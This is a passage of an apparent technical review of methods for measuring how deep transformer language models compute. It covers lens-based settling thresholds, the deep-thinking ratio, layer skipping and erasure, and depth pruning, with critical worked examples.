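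The top-k overlap expected by chance depends on the size of the vocabulary as well as on k. Two random sets of five tokens from a vocabulary of 150,000 almost never share a token. In a protein model whose vocabulary is the 20 standard amino acids, two such sets would have an average overlap of 0.25. A threshold of 0.3, which researchers have used for language models, would be barely above chance there. *From Words to Amino Acids* (2026), a study of protein models, uses top-1 overlap for this reason and also reports the KL divergence.

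In real models, different measures can give noticeably different depths for the same text. In *Do Agents Think Deeper?*, Cui and Luo (2026) applied two rules to logit-lens readings from models working as agents, which plan and use tools over several turns. Under the first rule, a prediction settles when the KL divergence falls below half of its maximum. Under the second, it settles when the top-5 overlap exceeds 0.3. On research tasks, the two rules gave layers 44 and 45 for Qwen3-30B-Instruct, 31 and 36 for GLM-4.5-Air, and 55 and 62 for Minimax-M2.

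Layer 62 is the last layer of Minimax-M2. Between layers 55 and 61, the prediction counts as settled under the KL rule, even though the lens's top five tokens overlap with the model's by no more than 30 per cent.

### Absolute and relative thresholds

A relative threshold, such as half of the maximum, is useful for KL divergence, which has no upper limit, because it adapts to how far a model's early readings are from the output. But it also makes the settling depth depend on the largest reading. If the first distance in the ten-layer example were 1.9 instead of 0.95, half of the maximum would be 0.95, and both crossings would be at layer 2, even though the readings from layer 2 onwards were unchanged.

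A relative threshold may also be far too lenient. The logit lens's KL divergence in SmolLM3 averages 29 nats over the layers, so its maximum is at least 29 nats, and a threshold of half the maximum is at least 14.5 nats. If the model's final output gives a token a probability of 1, a reading with a divergence of 14.5 nats gives that token a probability of about one in two million. That reading would meet the threshold despite being far from the final prediction.

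Hu and colleagues' KL rule also uses half of the maximum, and this problem may explain one of their results. For a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model on grade-school mathematics, the KL rule gave layer 1 and the overlap rule gave layer 23. On the other two tests, the KL rule gave layers 20 and 24 for the same model. A very high divergence at layer 0 would be enough to produce the layer 1 result. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their lens-based measures are somewhat unstable.

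An absolute threshold avoids this dependence on the worst layer, and it is easier to interpret when the measure has a fixed range. The result can still depend on whether a prediction counts as settled when its distance exactly equals the threshold, especially for averaged curves with long flat stretches.

### When the first crossing is a lucky guess

First crossing is most misleading in the early layers, where the tuned lens mostly predicts very common tokens. Gupta and colleagues attribute this to a lack of context, since after one layer the model has had little opportunity to combine information from different positions. Without that information, common tokens are the best guess. The ten most common tokens make up 23 to 25 per cent of the text in the study.

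Most of these early predictions change by the final layer. In Pythia 6.9B, about 80 per cent of the first-layer readings that were among the ten most common tokens differed from the final prediction. For readings outside the hundred most common tokens, the figure was close to 100 per cent. Readings from deeper layers are less likely to change.

The remaining 20 per cent are the problem for first crossing. More than three quarters of first-layer readings are among the ten most common tokens, so this 20 per cent amounts to roughly 15 per cent of all positions. The model's final prediction is one of these ten tokens at about 34 per cent of positions. Top-1 match with first crossing would therefore count nearly half of those predictions as settled at layer 1.

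Some of these matches reflect real information, since "the" is a sensible guess after "of", but others are coincidences. If "the" is the top prediction at layer 1, gives way to "a" at layer 2 and returns for good at layer 21, its first crossing is layer 1, even though the top prediction differs from the final one for the next 19 layers. Its last crossing is layer 21.

This affects comparisons between kinds of words. In Pythia 6.9B and Llama 3 8B, determiners such as "the" first reached the top rank around layer 5 on average, and nouns, verbs and adjectives closer to layer 20. Gupta and colleagues attribute the early arrival of determiners and similar words to the initial guessing. The word types came in the same order with last crossing, so temporary matches can't explain the whole gap. But last crossing doesn't exclude lucky guesses. If "the" is ranked first from the first layer to the last,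 both rules give layer 1, even if the model has evidence for it only much later.

In Balogh's tuned-lens results for GPT-2 Small, the word that came next in the text was the top reading at the embedding or after at least one layer for 46.9 per cent of tokens. It was the model's final prediction for only 39.0 per cent, so at 7.9 per cent of positions the correct word was on top at some point but lost its place by the end. These figures measure agreement with the text rather than with the model's own output, but they show that a first crossing can be temporary.

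A deeper model also has more layers at which an early reading can match the final token by chance. If each reading had an independent 5 per cent chance of matching, the chance of at least one match would be 40 per cent over 10 layers and 64 per cent over 20. Readings from neighbouring layers are far from independent, so the real effect is smaller. It still tends to make first crossings earlier in deeper models, which is a reason to check comparisons between model sizes with last crossing as well.

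To estimate how many early predictions match the final one by chance, a researcher can compare each with the final prediction at another, randomly chosen position. If 9 per cent of first-layer predictions match the final prediction at their own position and 6 per cent match the one at a random position, most of the apparent early settling is coincidence.

### Averaging distances or averaging depths

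A researcher with thousands of tokens can average their distances at each layer and apply the threshold to the resulting curve, or find each token's settling depth and average those depths. The two methods can give very different results.

Suppose that in a 32-layer model, half of the tokens drop from a distance of 1 to 0 at layer 4, and the other half do so at layer 28. The average distance is then 0.5 from layer 4 to layer 27, so the average curve settles at layer 4 with a threshold of 0.50 but at layer 28 with a threshold of 0.49. Averaging the tokens' individual settling depths gives layer 16, where no token settles.

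The mix of tokens has a similar effect. If 51 per cent of the tokens settled at layer 4, rather than 50 per cent, the average distance in the middle layers would be 0.49, and both thresholds would give layer 4. If only 49 per cent did, both would give layer 28. Two texts that differ slightly in their share of easy tokens could therefore appear to need very different depths.

When each token's distance drops suddenly from 1 to 0, the average distance is the share of tokens that haven't settled. A threshold of 0.5 on the average curve gives the layer by which half of the tokens have settled, and a threshold of 0.1 gives the layer by which 90 per cent have. Changing this threshold changes which tokens determine the answer, whereas a threshold applied to a single token sets how close its early prediction must be to the final one.

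With KL divergence, a few extreme tokens can also dominate the average. If 99 tokens have already fallen to 0.1 nats and one is still at 30, the average is about 0.4 nats, and 0.3 of that comes from the one token.

Published studies use both orders of averaging. Gupta and colleagues find the crossing layer for each token and then average those layers. Hu and colleagues report one whole-number layer for each model and test, which suggests that they applied their thresholds to an averaged curve. The results of two such studies may differ partly because of the order of averaging.

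The split in the invented model is extreme, but Balogh's results show a milder version in GPT-2 Small. The table gives the share of all tokens for which the correct word first became the tuned lens's top reading in each part of the model:

| First on top | Share of tokens |
|---|---|
| At the embedding or after layer 1 | 9.7% |
| After layers 2 to 5 | 5.3% |
| After layers 6 to 12 | 31.9% |
| Never | 53.1% |

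Among tokens for which the correct word is the top prediction at some layer, it first becomes so at layer 6.6 on average, and the median is layer 8. These tokens form an early group and a late group with few between them, which neither figure shows. Lucky guesses are most likely in the early group, so that group lowers the average for a reason that may have little to do with computation.

### The deep-thinking ratio

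The deep-thinking ratio, which Chen and colleagues introduced, is the share of tokens in a model's answer that settle late. They proposed it as a measure of how much effort a model puts into an answer, partly because it correlates with accuracy. The calculation starts with the logit lens and the Jensen–Shannon divergence $D_{t,l}$ between the reading for token $t$ after layer $l$ and the final distribution. They then take the smallest divergence so far:

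$$\bar{D}_{t,l} = \min_{j \le l} D_{t,j}$$

The settling depth $c_t$ is the first layer at which this running minimum is no greater than $g$, which they set to 0.5. A token counts as deep if it settles in roughly the last 15 per cent of the layers:

$$c_t \ge \lceil \rho L \rceil, \quad \rho = 0.85$$

The brackets mean rounding up, so in OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, which has 36 layers, the deep region starts at layer 31 (0.85 × 36 = 30.6). The ratio is the number of deep tokens divided by $T$, the number of tokens in the answer.

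Chen and colleagues introduce the running minimum "to enforce a strict notion of settling". It has no such effect, as the ten-layer example shows:

| Layer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.48 | 0.30 | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0 |
| Smallest so far | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0 |
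| Largest from here on | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.48 | 0.30 | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0 |

The running minimum falls to 0.5 at the layer where the distance first does, and it can't rise afterwards. The rule therefore counts a prediction as settled the first time the distance reaches 0.5, even if it later rises again. A stricter rule would use the largest distance from each layer onwards, which gives layer 6 instead of layer 3.

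The name "deep-thinking ratio" now refers to both rules. In *Integrated and Cross-Architecture Interpretation of LLM Reasoning*, Yauw, Kou and Yang (2026) use the ratio with the same values of 0.5 and 0.85, but require the divergence to stay below the threshold at all later layers. They also normalise the stream before applying the output matrix, which the formula of Chen and colleagues does not do. Without normalisation, the logits depend on the length of the stream vector as well as its direction.

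Yauw and colleagues complain that the measure "fires on too many tokens" to be useful alone. Their use of a token's last threshold crossing may contribute to this. The last crossing can't come before the first, so with the same lens and threshold, using the last crossing always yields at least as many deep tokens as using the first.

They therefore combine it with a second measure, which selects tokens whose final state is most strongly related to the correct answer. On average, 82 per cent of the selected tokens were also deep, which they take as evidence that tokens important for reasoning need more computation. But the overlap supports this only if fewer than 82 per cent of all tokens are deep, because otherwise a random selection would overlap at least as much.

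#### How the thresholds affect the ratio

Chen and colleagues' formulas don't specify the base of the logarithm, but the divergence must be in bits unless they rescaled it. They tried values of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 for $g$, and report a positive relationship between the ratio and accuracy at 0.75. In nats, the divergence can't exceed 0.69, so at that threshold every token would settle at layer 1 and every answer would have the same ratio, zero. With natural logarithms, the equivalent of a 0.5 threshold is about 0.35.

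The tests used GPT-OSS-20B at its highest reasoning setting on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. With $\rho$ fixed at 0.85, the ratios' relationship with accuracy was weaker at a threshold $g$ of 0.25 than at 0.5 or 0.75. Raising the threshold lowered the ratios because a looser definition of closeness lets tokens settle earlier. With $g$ fixed at 0.5, varying $\rho$ across 0.8, 0.85, 0.9 and 0.95 changed the size of the ratios, but their relationship with accuracy remained positive.

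They write that in the second test a lower $\rho$ narrows the deep region and so reduces the ratio, but under their formula a lower $\rho$ widens the region. GPT-OSS-20B has 24 layers, so the deep region contains the last five layers when $\rho$ is 0.8 and the last two when it is 0.95. Every token that is deep at 0.95 is also deep at 0.8, so lowering $\rho$ can only raise the ratio or leave it unchanged. They also describe 0.9 and 0.95 as overly restrictive, which agrees with the formula but not with their explanation.

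The tests support 0.5 and 0.85 for one model on one set of questions. They don't show that these values suit other models, or that a given ratio means the same thing across models. Chen and colleagues warn that the ratio might not be comparable even between modes of one model. At higher reasoning settings, GPT-OSS-120B was more accurate but had lower ratios.

They suggest that longer answers lower the ratio by adding tokens to its denominator. That happens only if the added tokens are deep less often than the rest. In one of their examples, a wrong answer of 27,724 tokens had a ratio of 13.9 per cent, and a correct answer of 3,725 tokens to the same question had a ratio of 19.0 per cent. Despite its lower ratio, the wrong answer had about 3,850 deep tokens, compared with about 710 in the correct one, so the number of deep tokens is worth reporting too.

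#### Other distances

Chen and colleagues also calculated the ratio with two other distances, for GPT-OSS-120B on two mathematics competitions. One was KL divergence, and the other was 1 minus the cosine similarity between the intermediate and final streams, which needs no lens. The correlations with accuracy were:

| Distance | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Jensen–Shannon divergence | 0.87 | 0.90 |
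| 1 − cosine similarity | 0.63 | 0.17 |
| KL divergence | −0.70 | 0.41 |

Changing the distance reversed the sign of the correlation for the same model and competition. Each correlation comes from only five groups of answers, so the exact values are uncertain, but the differences are large.

The result of this comparison may depend as much on the threshold as on the distance measure. Chen and colleagues kept the same configuration for all three measures, and if that included the threshold of 0.5, the tests were not equally strict. If the final prediction is certain, a KL divergence of 0.5 bits requires the reading to give the predicted token a probability of at least 71 per cent, while the same Jensen–Shannon divergence requires only 29 per cent. For the cosine measure, a threshold of 0.5 requires the two streams to be within 60 degrees of each other. A fairer comparison would adjust each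 threshold until all three measures classified the same share of tokens as deep.

Chen and colleagues suggest that KL performed badly because early readings spread their probability over many tokens, which can make the divergence artificially small. This is hard to reconcile with their formula. If the final prediction puts all its probability on one token and an early reading spreads its probability evenly over 1,000 tokens, including that one, the KL divergence is about 10 bits, far above the threshold. The mismatch in strictness seems a more likely explanation, but confirming it would require a test with adjusted thresholds.

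### What to report

A single settling depth is hard to interpret unless readers know at least the lens, the distance and its unit, the threshold, the type of crossing, and the order of averaging. For KL divergence, they also need to know the order of the two distributions.

Reporting the depth at several thresholds is more useful than reporting it at one carefully chosen value. For the Jensen–Shannon divergence, thresholds of 0.1, 0.25 and 0.5 bits would cover a wide range, from readings close to the final distribution to readings that may still favour another token. If the threshold is relative, the results should include the maximum and the layer where it occurs, so readers can see whether one extreme reading has determined the depth.

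Reporting both the first and last crossings shows how often predictions come close and then move away. If the two crossings are usually the same, the choice between them hardly matters. If they are far apart, researchers need to compare the first crossings with randomly matched predictions before interpreting those crossings as early computation.

A curve can show the share of tokens that have settled by each layer. In the invented 32-layer model, it would rise to 50 per cent at layer 4, stay there until layer 27 and reach 100 per cent at layer 28. Separate curves for common and rare tokens would show whether the tokens that settle early are mostly words like "the". Curves comparing two models should use the same text and thresholds. If which model settles earlier depends on the threshold, the results don't support a general claim that one settles earlier than the other.

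## Removing layers to test whether they are needed

A prediction can be readable before the model has finished computing it, so a lens can't establish whether the remaining layers are needed. Removing a layer is a more direct test. If the output is the same without the layer, the model didn't need it for that output. Some researchers skip a layer for a single run and trace the effects through the rest of the model. Others delete layers permanently and test the smaller model.

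### Tracing the effects of a skipped layer

Csordás and colleagues first run a prompt through the model normally and record the stream after every layer. They then run it again without layer $s$, so the next layer receives the stream that would have entered layer $s$. With bars marking the second run, the relative change in the update of a later layer $l$ is

$$\frac{\|(h_{l+1} - h_l) - (\bar{h}_{l+1} - \bar{h}_l)\|}{\|h_{l+1} - h_l\|}$$

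If an update changes from (3, 4) to (3, 1), the difference has length 3 and the original update has length 5, so the relative change is 0.6. The change in the output is measured by the straight-line distance between the two probability distributions, because it gives clearer plots than KL divergence. The distance from (0.9, 0.1) to (0.5, 0.5) is 0.57, and the largest possible distance is 1.41.

Another version of the experiment isolates the effect on later tokens. The researchers pick a position in the text, skip the layer only for tokens up to that position, and measure changes only in the tokens after it. Any effect must then have travelled between positions through attention.

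In Llama 3.1 70B, skipping a layer in the first half changed the updates of many later layers, while skipping one in the second half changed them much less. Layers in the second half, apart from a few near the top, also had almost no effect on the updates at later tokens. The second half had little effect on predictions at those tokens, but it mattered about as much as the first half for the current token's prediction. Csordás and colleagues conclude that the second half makes important but mostly independent refinements to the current prediction.

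The architecture explains some of this pattern. A layer's output can reach later tokens only through attention in higher layers, so the output of layer 80, the last layer, can't reach them, and the output of layer 79 can reach them only through layer 80. Layers in the second half also make smaller updates, so skipping one leaves the inputs of the following layers almost unchanged.

In Qwen 3 32B, the late layers also have little effect on later tokens, but the early layers seem not to build on what other layers have written at earlier positions either. The model seems to combine information from different positions only from about layer 40, and a single layer does most of the combining.

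Skipping a layer can affect a later one directly or through the layers in between. Csordás and colleagues find the direct effects by subtracting one layer's update from the input of each later layer and leaving everything else as it was in the normal run. (Their printed formula subtracts the whole stream $h_s$, but their description refers to the layer's contribution.) In Llama 3.1 70B, only a few pairs of layers have strong direct effects across tokens, and the two layers in a pair can be far apart.

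### Why independent layers can still be necessary

A layer that doesn't build on earlier results may still be needed. Suppose a model is choosing between two words, and the wrong one leads by 1 logit before the last five layers. Each of these layers adds 0.4 to the right word's logit, whatever the others do. The right word therefore finishes 1 logit ahead, with a probability of 73 per cent.

Skipping one of the five layers doesn't change the updates of the other four, so the relative change is zero. But the probability of the right word falls to 65 per cent. Skipping three layers lowers it to 45 per cent, which makes the answer wrong. The model therefore needs at least three of these layers, even though none of them uses another's result.

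The five layers are independent, so they could also run in parallel. They count as one step if effective depth means the length of a chain of computation, but as at least three layers if it means the number of layers the model needs. The evidence from Llama that late layers barely affect one another concerns the length of the chain, and doesn't show that an engineer could delete those layers.

### What the maximum shows

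Csordás and colleagues report the largest change over all positions and prompts. If skipping a layer changes 999 predictions by 0.01 and one by 0.8, the mean change is 0.011 but the maximum is 0.8, the same as for a layer whose absence changes every prediction by 0.8.

A low maximum is therefore strong evidence that an effect is small, but a high one is only weak evidence that the effect is large for most tokens. Late layers in Llama 3.1 70B barely affect one another even at the most sensitive position in the sample. Their importance for the current token is less certain, because it could come from a few tokens. Reporting the median as well would show whether it does. The maximum also tends to rise with the number of tokens tested, so comparisons between models should use the same number.

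### Residual erasure

Residual erasure removes everything the model has accumulated at one position, whereas skipping a layer removes only one update. Csordás and colleagues replace the residual stream at that position, after a chosen layer, with the average stream at the same depth over many examples. They leave the other positions alone and measure the largest change in the probabilities of the answer's tokens. If erasing a number in a sum after layer 10 changes the answer, but erasing it after layer 40 does not, the model has finished using that position by layer 40.

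On an arithmetic problem, all the tokens remained important until about the middle layers of Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, and erasing them later had little effect. The result was less clear for a question with two reasoning steps, but erasing tokens in the second half of the layers again had little effect. Qwen 3 models used the tokens through more of their layers.

Skipping late layers has little effect on later tokens, which shows only that what those layers write is hardly used at other positions. Erasure tests whether late layers at the answer position still read what early layers wrote at positions in the prompt. In these examples, they mostly don't. Erasure reveals little about the final position, because the model reads the answer from there and needs that state until the end.

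The training task may affect how many layers make use of a token. Csordás and colleagues trained a transformer with 244 million parameters on arithmetic problems. When it was trained to predict both questions and answers, erasing tokens in the second half of its layers had little effect, as in the large models. It used significantly more of its layers when trained to predict only the answers. They suggest that predicting the questions, which are largely random, takes up capacity. Their evidence comes from inspecting individual examples, and fine-tuning Llama 3.2 3B on answers alone didn't have the same effect.

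### Deleting and swapping single layers

Deleting one layer usually does limited harm to ordinary text prediction. Belrose and colleagues found that only the first layer was crucial and that removing any other raised perplexity almost imperceptibly. In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) ran a broader test on four GPT-2 and four Pythia models, using a million tokens of text. They deleted each layer in turn and also swapped neighbouring layers.

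These changes generally preserved 72 to 95 per cent of the original model's prediction accuracy, and models with more layers were more robust to them. However, deleting or swapping the first layer made the model spread its probability over many tokens, as did swapping the last two layers of the Pythia models. Lad and colleagues regard the first layer as an extension of the embedding, without which the rest of the model receives input unlike any it received in training.

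Swapping middle layers did less harm than deleting them, so the contribution of these layers matters more than their exact order. This fits the idea that many of them make partly independent refinements. GPT-2 was more robust than Pythia, but the two families differ in training and layer size, so the comparison doesn't show why.

Two layers may look interchangeable in one test and different in another. *No Free Swap* (Garcia, 2026) compared swapping two layers with overwriting one by a copy of the other. Both tests measure the KL divergence from the original output, and Garcia used each to choose layers for removal. Removing three layers from Qwen3-8B raised perplexity by 10 per cent when the layers were chosen using the swapping test, but by 48 per cent when they were chosen using the copying test. In Llama 3.1 8B, the increases were 40 and 39 per cent.

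### Choosing layers to delete permanently

*ShortGPT* (Men, Xu and colleagues, 2024) is one of two 2024 studies that set the pattern for later work on permanent removal, or depth pruning. It ranks layers by Block Influence, which is 1 minus the cosine similarity between the stream before and after a layer. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) defines the score as an average over tokens and texts. A layer that changes the stream from (10, 0) to (13, 4) scores 0.04, and one that changes it to (7, 4) scores 0.13. ShortGPT deletes the layers with the lowest scores, and the paper reports keeping about 90 per cent of a model's performance while removing about 25 per cent of its parameters.

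In *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024) removed the block of consecutive layers whose input and output were most alike, then "healed" the model with a small amount of further training. They also tried a simpler method, removing the deepest layers except the last one. Without healing, this method quickly reduced question-answering accuracy to near chance, but after healing it performed nearly as well as choosing the block by similarity.

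Csordás and colleagues report that this approach removed half of a model's layers without much effect on the knowledge test MMLU, but performance on mathematics fell. The conclusion that knowledge questions require half the layers and mathematics requires all of them depends on how well the score identifies unnecessary layers.

Hinostroza, Toro Icarte and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity*, compared each layer's cosine-based score with the change in accuracy after removing that layer. They tested the middle 28 layers of three models on ten datasets. The correlation was −0.46 in Pythia, −0.23 in Mistral and −0.15 in OLMo. A negative correlation is expected, because removing a layer with a higher score should reduce accuracy more. In OLMo, layer 16 had a very low score, but removing it reduced accuracy by 66 per cent on average.

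Their measure of relevance corrects for guessing:

$$1 - \frac{\max(\text{accuracy without the layer} - \text{chance},\, 0)}{\text{accuracy of the full model} - \text{chance}}$$

If chance accuracy is 25 per cent and removing a layer lowers accuracy from 65 to 45 per cent, the model has lost half of its advantage over guessing, so the layer's relevance is 0.5.

They also proved that the mismatch between a layer's score and the effect of removing it can be as large as possible. For any set of distinct labelled texts, there is a transformer that labels every text correctly, but labels every text incorrectly when its lowest-scoring layer is removed. That layer makes a tiny change, which later layers amplify. The other layers score higher because they make large changes in directions that don't affect the answer.

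Hinostroza and colleagues repeated the test of Gromov et al. on Llama 3 8B, but removed layers one at a time, each time choosing the layer whose removal reduced accuracy least on the task's training set. Accuracy on HellaSwag stayed above 75 per cent with 22 per cent of the layers removed, whereas cosine-based pruning had suggested that the task needed nearly every layer. Removing two layers also reduced accuracy only slightly on GSM8K, the mathematics test. Part of the apparent difference between tasks therefore came from choosing the wrong layers to remove.

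Cosine scores can also fail suddenly. *SimDiff* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares ShortGPT with a method that uses both the change in the stream's direction and the length of the update. The table gives average accuracy on eight multiple-choice tests for the version of this method that squares the length.

| Layers removed from Llama 3.1 8B | ShortGPT | SimDiff |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 62.8% | 62.8% |
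| 4 | 56.5% | 56.6% |
| 6 | 52.8% | 53.0% |
| 8 | 36.8% | 49.0% |
| 10 | 39.2% | 43.4% |
| 12 | 38.7% | 38.8% |

ShortGPT keeps 84 per cent of the model's original accuracy with six layers removed and 59 per cent with eight removed, while SimDiff keeps 78 per cent with eight removed. These percentages overstate how much the model retains, because guessing would score about 34 per cent on these tests. With eight layers removed, ShortGPT keeps only about a tenth of the model's advantage over guessing, and SimDiff keeps about half.

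Chen, Zhang and colleagues suggest that cosine scores fail because they ignore the length of an update. But their method, SimDiff, also tunes the balance between direction and length by measuring perplexity on sample text, so some of its advantage may come from checking the output. Accounting for length doesn't always prevent a collapse in performance. With 12 layers removed from Mistral 7B, perplexity was 1,833 with ShortGPT, 1,131 with the squared version of SimDiff and 48 with a version that uses absolute differences.

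The way researchers calculate Block Influence may also matter. Garcia used the score to select layers 2, 3 and 5 of Llama 3.1 8B, and removing them raised perplexity from 8.3 to 49. Removing three randomly chosen layers raised it only to 11.7. Gahtan and colleagues also ranked the model's layers by Block Influence, but perplexity only about doubled when they skipped four of them. If one ranking based on the score fails, that is therefore weak evidence about the others.

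### How scoring changes which layers seem necessary

Even a method that checks the model's output has to define what counts as damage. *Rethinking Layer Redundancy* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) tested two definitions on three 8-billion-parameter models. One was perplexity on web text. The other, the task likelihood margin, measured how strongly the model's likelihoods favoured the right answers to commonsense questions. The layers selected for removal using perplexity were mostly neighbours in the middle and later parts of the models, while those selected using the task measure were more spread out.

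The table shows the results of removing nine layers from Qwen3-8B. The researchers scored each layer by removing it alone, then deleted the nine that seemed least important. Perplexity is averaged over three collections of text, and accuracy over six commonsense tests.

| Layers chosen by | Perplexity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 15.6 | 74.1% |
| Perplexity on web text | 32.4 | 54.7% |
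| Task likelihood margin | 54,071 | 53.3% |

The two pruned models have nearly the same accuracy, but one has almost lost the ability to predict text. Its perplexity of 54,071 is equivalent to guessing among about 54,000 equally likely tokens. Someone who looked only at accuracy would conclude that the two sets of nine layers were about equally dispensable.

Kim and colleagues changed the scoring rule and the text together, so the study can't separate the two effects. They also used a single random seed. Their claim that calibration matters more than the search method holds for perplexity but not for accuracy. Changing the calibration shifted average accuracy by at most 5.8 percentage points, while changing the search method shifted it by up to 7.5.

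Hinostroza and colleagues also found that a pruned model's accuracy depended on the calibration data used to choose which layers to remove. Llama 3 8B averaged 70.0 per cent on eight tests before pruning. After they removed 25 per cent of the model, it averaged 65.0 per cent if they had chosen the layers with a mixture of data from all eight tests, but 50.2 per cent if they had used general web text. Particular layers also mattered for some tasks and not others. Removing layer 14 of OLMo reduced its accuracy by about 41 per cent on mathematical instructions but only about 1 per cent on programming instructions.

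How much accuracy falls when layers are removed depends on how the model has to answer. In *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning*, Song, Wang and colleagues (2025) removed layers from Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B and tested them on MMLU in three ways. Two compare the likelihoods the model assigns to the possible answers, and the third has the model write until it gives an answer. Under both likelihood methods, accuracy fell mainly when the earliest layers were removed. When the models had to write their answers, removing middle and deep layers also caused substantial drops.

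Likelihood scoring is more lenient than scoring written answers because it compares only the probabilities of the listed options. Suppose the right answer is B, and a model with layers removed gives B a probability of 2 per cent, A, C and D 1 per cent each, and "the" 50 per cent. Likelihood scoring marks this as correct because B has a higher probability than the other letters. If the model has to write its answer, it starts with "the" and may never give B.

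Errors can also accumulate when a model generates text. The layer-skipping experiments on later tokens use a fixed text, so a changed prediction doesn't alter the subsequent input, but during generation each chosen token becomes part of it. If a model with skipped layers has a 1 per cent chance of making an unrecoverable error at each token, it will complete a 200-token solution only 13 per cent of the time. Late layers can therefore be vital for a long answer even if they contribute almost nothing to later positions through attention.

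Song and colleagues also tested other tasks. These are the largest approximate drops in accuracy that they report:

| Test | Model | How the model answers | Largest drop | Most sensitive layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | Llama 3.1 8B | Likelihood | 30 points | Early |
| MathQA | Llama 3.1 8B | Likelihood | 6 points | Early, with some effect in the middle |
| Retrieving a stored value | Llama 3.1 8B | Likelihood | 80 points | First few |
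| GSM8K | Qwen3-8B | Writing | More than 50 points | Several, including 6, 23 and 35 |

GSM8K results may differ from those on the other tests because of the subject, the model or the form of the answer. MMLU gives clearer evidence about the effect of scoring, because the questions and models stay the same. But a model with layers removed can fail to give a correct written answer because it repeats itself or does not follow the required format, even if it still ranks the right option highest. The drop in written accuracy may therefore overstate the loss of knowledge.

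### Unfamiliar inputs and retraining

Removing a layer takes away its computation and also gives later layers a residual stream that they never received in training. Suppose a layer adds the same vector for every text. That vector carries no information about any particular text, but later layers were trained with it present. Skipping the layer could therefore ruin the prediction, even though replacing its update with the average update would change nothing.

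A large drop in performance therefore doesn't prove that the layer performs a complex or valuable computation. Replacing the layer's update with an average tests whether the model needs the part of the update that varies between inputs. The linear replacements that Muhtar and colleagues used test whether the model needs more than a simple transformation. Researchers who report both tests alongside ordinary skipping can distinguish a layer that does little from one whose computation is easy to imitate.

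Retraining reduces the problem of unfamiliar inputs, but it changes what the experiment measures. Gromov and colleagues argue that retraining repairs the mismatch where they removed the block and doesn't add new knowledge. Their evidence is that, after brief retraining, a model missing a poorly chosen block performs almost as well as one missing a well-chosen block. The same result would occur if the remaining layers had learned to do some of what the removed layers did.

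Hinostroza and colleagues found that, with 25 per cent of layers removed, even a random choice was competitive after retraining on the task. Larger cuts made the choice matter more. On a scale where guessing scores 0 and perfect accuracy scores 100, models with half their layers removed scored 42.2 with the accuracy-based choice, 31.2 with the cosine-based choice and 20.5 with a random choice. (The researchers picked the best stage of retraining using the test set, which makes all these scores somewhat optimistic.)

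Success after retraining shows that a smaller model can learn or recover the task, but the original model may still have used the deleted layers. Chen, Zhang and colleagues removed 12 layers from Llama 3.1 8B with the squared version of SimDiff, and one pass through a small instruction dataset raised average accuracy from 38.8 to 50.1 per cent. Without more evidence, it is impossible to tell how much of that increase came from repair and how much from new learning.

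Fine-tuning can improve a pruned model simply by adapting it to the training text. Giving the unpruned model the same extra training helps to separate this general benefit from recovery specific to pruning. After controlling for the general benefit, Garcia found that 200 steps of fine-tuning recovered 48 to 60 per cent of the perplexity increase caused by pruning Qwen3-8B. Even with this control, the remaining layers could have learned to replace the missing ones.

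### Layers that can go singly but not together

Testing layers one at a time can make necessary work look unnecessary. Suppose a model's candidate answers are Canberra and Sydney, and Sydney leads by 2 logits after layer 9. Layer 10 adds 4 logits to Canberra. Layer 12 is a backup that adds 4 logits to Canberra only if Sydney is still ahead.

The model might instead contain a pair of layers that cancel. Canberra leads by 2 after layer 9, layer 10 adds 5 in favour of Sydney, and layer 12 always adds 5 in favour of Canberra. The table gives Canberra's final lead in both cases:

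| Layers removed | Backup pair | Cancelling pair |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 2 |
| Layer 10 | 2 | 7 |
| Layer 12 | 2 | −3 |
| Both | −2 | 2 |

With the backup pair, removing either layer alone leaves the output unchanged, but removing both makes the answer wrong. Adding up the results of single removals would suggest that the model needs neither layer, when it needs one of them. With the cancelling pair, layer 12 seems essential when it is the only layer removed, although the model still works with both removed.

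Tracing a skipped layer's effects through the model would reveal that layer 12 acts as a backup for layer 10, because this method measures the layers' updates as well as the output. When layer 10 is skipped, layer 12's update changes from 0 to 4 logits, even though the final answer stays the same.

In real models, removing several layers often costs more than the single removals suggest. Garcia measured the perplexity of GPT-2 Medium, which has 24 layers:

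| Layers removed | Perplexity | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19.19 | – |
| 5 | 20.17 | 5.1% |
| 15 | 20.23 | 5.4% |
| 13 | 20.43 | 6.5% |
| 5 and 15 | 21.45 | 11.8% |
| 5, 13 and 15 | 23.46 | 22.3% |

Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss, so if the effects of removing each layer on the loss added up, the percentage increases in perplexity would compound to 10.8 per cent for two layers and 18.0 per cent for three. The actual increases are larger, and the gap is wider for three layers than for two.

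Testing every combination of layers is impractical, because there are about 3.4 million ways to remove 7 layers from a 32-layer model. Hinostroza and colleagues instead remove the least relevant layer, rescore the rest and repeat. Removing 25 per cent of Llama 3 8B this way took 4.6 hours on average, compared with 9 minutes using cosine scores. This method can still miss a pair of layers whose effects cancel out, because removing just one of them may look harmful.

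More elaborate searches for layers to remove don't reliably do better. When Kim and colleagues removed 7 layers from Llama 3 8B, scoring each layer once took about 9 minutes and gave an average accuracy of 58.0 per cent. Repeated scoring took 54 minutes and gave 60.7 per cent. A search that kept five candidate combinations at each step took nearly four hours and gave 60.1 per cent.

No practical search tests every combination of layers. If a model still meets the chosen standard with 24 of its 32 layers, then 24 are enough for that test, though fewer might also be enough. If it fails, a different set of 24 layers might still have worked.

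## Stopping the computation early

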